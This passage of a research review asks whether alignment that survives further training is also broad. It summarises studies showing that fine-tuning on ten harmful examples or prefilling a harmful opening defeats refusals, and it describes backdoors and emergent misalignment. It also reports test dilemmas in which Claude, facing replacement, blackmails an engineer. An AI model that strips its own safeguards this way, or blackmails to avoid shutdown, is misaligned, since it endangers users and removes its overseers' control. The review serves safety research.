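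Networks usually forget when new material overwrites the old. Here, removing examples should be enough to cause forgetting. The theory also predicts that forgetting will set in abruptly as the dataset shrinks past the critical size, and that the strength of the weight decay will not affect how much the network finally forgets, as long as there is some.

The stability hypothesis assumes that a rule lasts because many examples support it. Ungrokking is partly consistent with this, since the network loses the rule once too few examples are left. But it also shows that a network can lose even a broad behavior, because it replaced a rule that applied to every possible input with a solution that covered only a few.

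The theory may apply less to large language models, because it requires weight decay and enough repetition for the network to memorize the small dataset. But *Natural Ungrokking* found that a small language model could lose the pronoun rule when its training data changed, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial tasks. If it also affects safety training, a developer who kept training a model on a small set of refusals could narrow its general disposition to refuse without noticing, because the model would still refuse every request in the set.

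### Rote facts that become general

Change in the other direction can take very little training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first made language models memorize invented facts in a form that carried almost no meaning. For example, a model learned a woman's name, then a meaningless token, then her mother's name. The same token linked every mother-and-child pair, and a second token linked every author to a book. After 20 passes through 100 facts of each kind, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered only 36% of ordinary questions about them correctly.

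The researchers then fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the facts of each kind, using a single normal wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy rose to 76%. The model could now answer questions about facts left out of this fine-tuning, in wordings it had not trained on, and to some extent in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Its answers to unrelated questions did not change in the same way, so it wasn't just producing the second name in a memorized pair whenever the first appeared. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved.

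More thorough memorization led to better generalization. These are the results for facts about authors:

| Passes spent memorizing | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new wordings after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The second round of training could be even smaller. After thorough memorization, eight passes over one fact in one wording were enough for the model to reach about 75% accuracy on new wordings.

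The meaningless token seems to have made this possible. During memorization, the model's internal activity increasingly grouped the facts by type, so the second round only needed to connect each token to a relation the model had already learned in pretraining, such as motherhood. When the researchers had the model memorize pairs of names without the token, it did not generalize. The puzzles that the *HUBBLE* models memorized also had no shared marker, which may be why those models could not transfer them to a new format.

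The facts remained hard to use in other ways. After further training on some reversed facts, the model could name a given mother's child only 26% of the time when it had not practiced that fact in reverse. It correctly answered 36% of questions that required combining two facts, such as where a woman's child had studied, compared with 14% without the memorization stage. With the relevant facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% on the reversed questions and 95% on the two-fact questions.

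These results make it harder to classify a behavior as memorized or general from a single test. After the first round of training, the facts would have looked like rote learning, but a little more training let the model use them to answer many kinds of question. This new use can also be harmful. Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorized 100 mother-and-child pairs and trained it further on statements that the mother was abusing the child in 50 of them. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs but still answered the original questions about motherhood correctly. A stability test that checked only those original answers would have missed the change.

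## What further training does to alignment

Developers usually add alignment late, in a short stage of fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can quickly undo it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before this fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied with 0.2% of the requests in AdvBench and Vicuna with 2.5%. Training on ten examples raised these rates to 85% and 89%, and training on a hundred raised them to 95% and 97%. When the training data also included a hundred safe examples, both models still refused almost all harmful requests, much as replay preserves other skills.

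Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to summarize conversations, and its rate of harmful answers on a standard test rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics raised it to only 3.3%. The same three datasets hardly affected Gemma, another chat model, whose rate never exceeded 2.9%. Harmful data did far more damage than harmless data in both models, as research on interference would predict, but similarity of topic can't explain why summaries harmed Llama 2 and not Gemma.

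### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues trace this fragility to the part of a response that safety training changes. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. The model's probability of giving the answer is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. If anything gets the model past that token, it will finish the answer as readily as before.

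Several of their experiments suggest that real safety training works much like this. On harmful test requests, the Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening is enough to make even an unaligned model look safe. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

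The researchers also compared the aligned and unaligned models at each position $t$ of a harmful answer $y$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57%.

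Harmful fine-tuning acts on the same few tokens. An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss and the gradients are largest there. Six training steps were enough to raise Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. To test whether the opening tokens mattered, Qi and colleagues used a loss that multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

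At the start of fine-tuning, the two probabilities are equal and $w_t = 1$. If a token then becomes ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, $w_t$ falls to 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t = 2$, and learning nearly stops. For later tokens, where $\beta_t = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.89. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 4.6% under this loss, compared with 88.9% under the usual loss. The model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well. How well its refusals survived fine-tuning therefore seems to have depended heavily on about the first five tokens.

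### Why training concentrates there

Ordinary safety data do little to train a model's behavior on later tokens. As Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write dialogues in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. Developers can instead reward or penalize the model's own responses, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation to penalize.

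*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds a mathematical explanation. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Suppose that after the first few tokens of a refusal, the unaligned model already gives each correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The paper proves that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than

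$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the model's raw scores for tokens respond to its weights. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ the limit is $0.2C$, and with $\epsilon = 0.0002$ it is $0.02C$. The cause is the one that shrinks influence scores for confident predictions: a model that already expects a token learns little from seeing it.

The rest of the proof follows training step by step. The first step hardly changes the later positions, so they stay predictable, and so the next step hardly changes them either. This holds for both ordinary fine-tuning and a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

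The evidence doesn't fully support this assumption. In Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, so later tokens still provide a substantial training signal. The proof also assumes a limit on the learning rate, which restricts how far the weights can move. It gives a good reason to expect training to change the opening most, but doesn't show that real safety training leaves everything else unchanged.

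### Depth in tokens and depth of disposition

Developers can make alignment deeper in this sense. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 further on 256 requests, and many of the training responses began harmfully and then turned into refusals. Supplying the start of a harmful answer then led to harmful content only 3% to 5% of the time. The model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training and measured how strongly the model suppressed unsafe tokens. Average suppression across the 20th to 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

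Training can make a model's alignment persist further into a response without extending it to more kinds of request. The suppression figures come from test examples like those in training, so they don't measure whether alignment extends to other kinds. A model trained only on requests about weapons might refuse them at the first, 20th and 100th token, yet help with any fraud. Its alignment would still be shallow in the sense used here, even though it persists many tokens into a response.

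A broad disposition could also work mainly through the first few tokens, since a refusal normally starts at the beginning of a response. The small divergence at later positions doesn't rule this out. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response, then examined the model's internal activity at those markers. The further the response had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful from harmless content. The model evidently still represented the harm while producing it, though the output alone would have suggested otherwise. This doesn't show that the model was disposed to avoid the harm.

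Qi and colleagues acknowledge that depth may have other dimensions too, including whether safety survives later training.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the amount of training data. They call it elasticity: further training disturbs a model's fit to small datasets much more than its fit to large ones, so the model drifts back toward its pretraining. The argument treats the model as a program for compressing text:

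1. Storing a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore store it in fewer bits. The compression rate $\gamma_i$ of dataset $i$ is its compressed length divided by its original length.
2. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ for their relative sizes.
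3. The model learns the mixture of all three, with each dataset weighted by its size.
4. To compare datasets, the researchers define a normalized rate $\tilde\gamma_i = \log M - \gamma_i$, where $M$ is the number of possible responses in their simplified model. They then calculate how it changes as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\tilde\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

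The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor, so the fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. If a model had 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, $k$ would be 10,000. A disturbance that changed the fit to pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token would then change the fit to alignment text by roughly one bit per token.

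Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull acts on both, but the weaker one stretches more. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of its spring, so

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's fit to dataset $i$.

The theorem is weaker support than it appears. Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in $\tilde\gamma$ as a worse fit, but the definition subtracts $\gamma$, so a rise means better compression. The mathematics therefore supports the ratio between the two changes, but not the claim that both fits get worse. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas a real model trains on them in sequence and usually sees only the newest. This matters because mixing in old data prevents much forgetting. The main theoretical limitation that Ji and colleagues name is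 their assumption that response probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in every dataset.

Evidence for the direction of the change has to come from experiments. In one, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models, saved each at three points in training, and collected responses from every saved version. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers take as a sign that models resist alignment. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss may also have been lower because the earlier versions' responses were easier to predict.

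The other main experiment tested what the researchers call rebound. They trained Llama 2 and Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training scored better before the second training but worse after it. Their scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so it isn't limited to good behavior.

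This result doesn't follow from the spring comparison. More alignment data should make the spring stiffer, so it should stretch less under the same pull, but the models with the most positive training fell furthest. Ji and colleagues also couldn't test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

If elasticity is even roughly right, a stability test partly measures how much data was used to train a behavior. The formula doesn't account for how broadly the behavior generalizes, so a model trained on a billion near-identical refusals could keep them longer than another model keeps a broad principle learned from ten thousand varied dialogues. Refusals might also fade quickly only because the safety dataset was small.

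### Rebound and the variety of the training data

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains rebound by how fine-tuning changes token probabilities, without referring to the size of the pretraining data. Each step makes the tokens in the new data more likely and the tokens the model currently predicts less likely. If the model predicts mostly aligned answers, most of the reduction falls on those answers.

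In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect related tokens and aligned and misaligned answers use different tokens, the change in alignment at a given position is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the model's answer is aligned. Token $i$ has probability $a_i$ among aligned answers and $b_i$ among the others, and its share of the new training data is $p_i$. The driving force is the effect of the new data, and the rebound force depends only on the model's current state.

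The sum of squares is large when answers are alike. Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If every aligned answer starts with the same token, the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about a tenth as strong. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones.

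The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more varied data reached higher safety scores. They also lost safety more slowly during further training on either harmful data or ordinary instructions, even when compared with other models at the same level of safety.

Of the studies discussed here, this one best supports the stability hypothesis, because more varied training led to more durable behavior. But the datasets varied mostly in their answers, so a model could learn to refuse in many styles and still recognize only the kinds of danger in its training set.

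Other results from the same study count against the hypothesis. Safety scores quickly returned to their starting level no matter how long the first stage of training had lasted. Emergent misalignment was also fragile, even though it by definition extends well beyond its training examples. A few steps of training on harmless data removed most of it.

Huang and colleagues first trained models for different lengths of time, reversed that training until their scores were close to the original level, then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first stage relearned the lost behavior faster, so the reversal hadn't fully erased it. Ebbinghaus found the same effect, called savings, in people. Elasticity alone doesn't explain it, because elasticity describes only a return toward pretraining. The effect also applied to misalignment, so a model that seems repaired may need only a few steps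 of bad training to misbehave again.

The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning on limited data and assumes that the way training on one example affects another stays fairly stable. The experiments test only the general pattern, because the two forces couldn't be measured directly in large models. They also leave open whether the theory holds at the scale of commercial training.

### Random changes to aligned weights

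Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a direction set by the data. Peng and colleagues also tried random directions. For each layer $i$, they drew a random direction $d_i$ and rescaled it to the size of that layer's weights $\theta_i$:

$$\theta_i(\alpha) = \theta_i + \alpha\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the added noise is a tenth as large as the weights. The experiment varied $\alpha$ in small steps and measured how often the model complied with 80 harmful requests.

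Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. All four stayed about as safe as before while their weights were within a certain distance of the original values, and abruptly became unsafe beyond it. They call the safe region a safety basin. Scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side.

The steep edge may partly reflect how safety was measured. The models always chose the most probable token, and a response counted as safe if it contained typical refusal phrases. The probability of a refusal's opening could therefore fall from 99% to 60% without changing the output. If a model opens most refusals the same way, many of them could fail at about the same distance. The models still wrote fluently after becoming unsafe, so the drop in safety wasn't just a loss of coherence.

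A wide basin gives little protection against harmful fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues summarize a basin by its average safety margin,

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big],$$

where $S(\alpha)$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with and $U$ means that all values in the range are equally likely. Llama 2 scored 85.3, and Vicuna scored 73.3 in one calculation and 77.4 in another. Llama 2 did keep slightly more of its safety after fine-tuning, but ten harmful examples still left it complying with 85% of requests. A comparison of two models can't establish that the score predicts durability.

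Geometry explains much of the difference between the effects of random and targeted changes. In a model with $n$ weights, a random change of length $D$ typically moves the weights only about $D/\sqrt{n}$ in any particular direction. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 84,000. So even a large random change hardly moves the model in the direction that would undo its refusals, while fine-tuning on harmful examples can follow that direction closely.

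*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5, another model with about 7 billion weights, kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when random noise with standard deviation 0.003 was added to every weight. Noise of that size moves the model a total distance of about 250. The paper uses this result to derive a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning moves the weights a given distance. This guarantee must hold even in the worst direction, so its strength depends on the standard deviation of 0.003, not the total distance of about 250, and it covers much shorter moves than the random ones the model tolerated.

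*AsFT* (2025) includes random directions in its formal definition of the basin, so a model can be well inside its basin and still lose its safety after a few training steps. Peng and colleagues found that slight random noise can also make a model safer by stopping many prompts designed to get past its safeguards from working, although their test on Llama 2 used only six such prompts.

### Values instilled before the usual fine-tuning

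If alignment is fragile because it comes late and uses little data, developers could try teaching values earlier. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning, in which the model trains on ordinary documents instead of dialogues. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used mid-training to teach compassion for animals, which standard alignment training largely ignores.

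Researchers had a language model write a few thousand documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent decisions and linked it to helpful, honest AI systems, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, either on these documents or on questions and answers with similar content. They tested it with 26 questions about animals in farming, research, city planning and other settings, and the model that wrote the documents graded the reasoning. The document-trained model scored 77% and the question-trained model 40%. Training on the documents also increased compassion toward humans, so the effect extended beyond animals.

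The paper's abstract reports that the advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, and concludes that such values may need deliberate preservation. However, the paper's list of contributions says the effect survives conventional fine-tuning. If the abstract is right, the compassion was fairly broad but did not last through further training.

The comparison also doesn't show that documents teach values better than dialogues do, because the amount of data could account for much of the gap. The document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the question-trained model's 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this difference.

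Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of later training matters. They fine-tuned two copies of a model mid-trained on 3,000 compassion documents, one on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and the other on 5,000 coding examples, with the same settings. They scored the original model and both copies on a later version of the animal test and on a separate test of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

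| Model | Animal test, English | Animal test, other languages | Moral reasoning, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training only | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Then helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Then coding | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

On the English animal test, the model kept 59% of its score after helpfulness training and all of it after coding training. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets would have judged the model's compassion fragile or durable depending on which they chose. This difference fits the prediction from research on interference that training on similar material does more damage, since the helpfulness examples were conversational answers much like those on the test.

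Training on coding didn't preserve the value under every training method. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses, with 1,500 prompts. The mid-trained model's average on the animal questions in all languages works out to about 44%, compared with 30.3% after coding training and 15.4% after helpfulness training.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that mid-training encoded compassion deeply, because the differences on the animal test also appeared in languages absent from the later fine-tuning. However, every model in the study started from the same mid-trained model. Without a comparison model that skipped mid-training, the experiment can't separate surviving compassion from a general change in the quality of answers. Training on coding raised the English moral reasoning score by 14 points, so it may have improved the model's answers to ethical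 questions whether or not the original compassion survived.

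## Whether durable alignment is also broad

Researchers could test whether durability is evidence of breadth by training a narrow and a broad version of the same behavior, disturbing both equally, and seeing which lasts longer. The closest experiment studied a bad behavior, emergent misalignment.

### Two solutions to the same training data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions paired with harmful answers. The model could fit this data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general. Models tend to learn the general solution, and may then give a harmful answer to someone who only says they are bored.

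Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), these measures show that the general solution is much easier for a model to reach than the narrow one. The stability hypothesis predicts this result, since both solutions fit the same data and the general one is more stable. The narrow solution may be less stable because the model has to both give harmful answers and recognize where to stop giving them, and a disturbance could damage either ability.

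Zhang and Weckauff's team looked for a narrow solution in a different way. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice several times, varying the learning-rate schedule, hoping that some run would reach a different solution. They looked for a run that fitted the financial advice at least as well as another but behaved much better on general questions. The gaps they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers, as sampling noise would. Either all the runs reached the same solution, or they reached different solutions that all produced broad misbehavior. This supports the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and it didn't measure stability.

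Even if the general solution is always more stable, the stable trait here is bad. An evaluator who treated stability as a sign of good values would prefer a model that is harmful on every topic to one that is harmful only on medicine. Stability could at most show that a disposition is general, so the evaluator would need other evidence that it is good.

### How general the general solution is

Emergent misalignment is broad, but it affects some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts from real chatbot users lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had another model grade its answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil averaged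 −0.73, so the models misbehaved less on prompts that were less like their training. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that gave the best result, so the correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts.

When the researchers changed the format of the training data but not its content, for example by turning medical questions into code-completion tasks, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also questioned an earlier claim that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between those produced by medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code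 direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

The general solution may therefore be several solutions, each broad but tied to the form of its training data. Such a disposition is only partly deep by the definition used here. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues shows that a broader solution can be more stable than a narrower one, but it does not show that stable behaviors extend to every unfamiliar case.

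The stability of emergent misalignment also depends on the disturbance. In the experiments of Huang, Chen and Dong, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found the same near-instant recovery, but traced its speed largely to a difference in response length between the harmful and harmless data. When the lengths were matched, models could still switch between misaligned and realigned as the training data changed. Similarly, refusals can withstand random noise in the weights but break down after a little harmful training.

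Measurements of emergent misalignment are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also describes why narrow training generalizes so broadly as an open question.

### Values tied to surface features

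For good behavior, most of the evidence concerns breadth alone. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models pick up a person's values or only the surface features that accompany them. The test has two parts:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between two AI assistants. The user always prefers, say, an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The value and the style predict the choices equally well.
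2. The model then predicts a new choice in which the styles have switched. One assistant avoids harm but writes informally, and the other promotes justice but writes formally.

The score is the share of new choices in which the model follows the value:

$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{\text{predictions that follow the value}}{\text{all predictions}}.$$

Guessing would give a Deep Value Generalization Rate (DVGR) of 0.50, but nine models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30, with scores from 0.23 to 0.40. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Tradition was the only value with a score above 0.50, at 0.51.

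A model can score low for good reason, because the user's past choices fit both explanations equally well and some people do care about writing style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. The benchmark also has no comparable human score. The people who checked it predicted 91% of choices correctly, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Models also did well when told which values were involved, so they seem to struggle to work out the value from the choices.

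The benchmark measures what models infer from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights, so it provides no information about durability. It does show how easily a model can give the expected answers on familiar cases while following the wrong feature, which is the problem with shallow alignment.

### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, changed the model's weights to try to stop it from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company plans to replace the model, which has found evidence of an engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

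They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried other kinds of data:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
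| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice dataset was the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. It still matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

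On a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations, the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on the held-out parts of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

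Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations. A large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

### Whether the broad improvements lasted

Part of *Teaching Claude Why* does measure durability. The researchers fine-tuned the document-trained models on ordinary chat data before the blackmail test, so the improvement had survived some further training. In another experiment, they applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first trained on the constitution documents. The benefit of the documents persisted.

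However, the reinforcement learning was a poor test of durability because it rewarded harmless behavior, which made it closer to extra practice than to a disturbance. The experiment also lacked the most relevant comparison, because none of the four versions had trained on dilemmas like the test. The results therefore don't show whether the narrow improvement from such training would have lasted just as long.

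The compassion for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught through documents may not have lasted, and the amount of data may partly explain why their result differed from Anthropic's. They used about 5 million tokens, while Anthropic expanded its dataset to more than 300 million, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the dataset grew. Elasticity would also favor the larger dataset. But the two projects used different models, tests and later training, so the cause is uncertain.

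In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a developer's description of intended behavior, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given the same fine-tuning could generalize to different values, depending on which spec the documents described. A stability test that measured only the behaviors in the shared fine-tuning data could give both models the same score.

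### How often alignment training generalizes

Anthropic's researchers have published both encouraging results and a cautious overall judgment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update briefly summarizes the team's experience and doesn't report an experiment, but it came out seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, which is also from Anthropic.

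Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found better generalization for specific faults. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with users, and the agents could measure their progress on public tests. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

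These findings are compatible. Reducing deception on one test and then on another is a smaller step than giving a model a character that governs all its behavior. Success on a larger model also shows that the training method transfers, but not that either model's behavior is broad.

Training on one value can also change others in ways that its description doesn't predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then tested each model on all 66, using situations in which two values conflict. If a model's alignment with some other value was $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect on that value was

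$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives $G = 0.5$, because it closes half of the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects (correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value predicted them better (correlation of up to 0.45). A developer therefore can't assume that training on one value will carry over to another just because the two have similar descriptions.

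Liu and colleagues also found that sets of values with similar internal representations tended to produce models more robust to adversarial pressure. This finding comes closest to linking durability with the structure of good values. But adversarial robustness usually means resistance to hostile prompts, which change only the input. A model could resist them well and still lose the same values after a little fine-tuning.

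### When durability and breadth come apart

Durability does not imply breadth, because some narrow habits are hard to remove. The clearest example in AI safety is a backdoor, in which a model learns to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Backdoors can survive later safety training. This may be because ordinary training data never contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't correct the model's response to it.

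A narrow refusal could last for the same reason. If a model refuses only requests that mention a particular chemical, and later training never mentions that chemical, the refusal might survive while a broader reluctance to cause harm wears away. The broader disposition affects more prompts, so later training is more likely to change it. Holton and colleagues found a similar drawback in people who applied more of their earlier learning to a new task.

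A broad disposition can also be easy to reverse. The compassion in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model may be an example, since it extended even to invented beings that never appeared in its training. Emergent misalignment is another example, and in ungrokking, a small network can lose a fully general rule even when the new training data are consistent with it. An evaluator who used durability to judge breadth would have classified all of these as narrow.

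### What the joint evidence permits

Durability is evidence of breadth only if broad behaviors survive a given disturbance more often than narrow ones do. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid \text{survived})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{survived})} = \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{survived} \mid \text{broad})}{P(\text{survived} \mid \text{narrow})}.$$

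Suppose an evaluator thinks that a refusal is equally likely to be broad or narrow, and that 80% of broad refusals and 60% of narrow ones would survive the test. Survival then raises the probability that the refusal is broad from 50% to 57%. If the two survival rates were swapped, survival would lower it to 43%.

Nobody has measured these rates for aligned behavior. The result from Soligo and colleagues suggests that the last ratio can exceed 1 when both solutions come from the same data. Huang, Chen and Dong also found that varied safety training produced more durable refusals, though the variety was mostly in the answers. Repetition and backdoors lower the ratio because they make narrow behaviors last. On the same model, the ratio could be above 1 for random noise and below 1 for fine-tuning.

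If two models learned the same behavior from equal amounts of equally repetitive data, and one keeps it better under the same disturbance, the evidence therefore gives a modest reason to suspect that this model learned a broader version. Evaluators rarely know that much about a commercial model's training. Without that knowledge, they can't be sure whether a higher stability score should raise or lower their estimate of breadth.

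## How an evaluator could use stability tests

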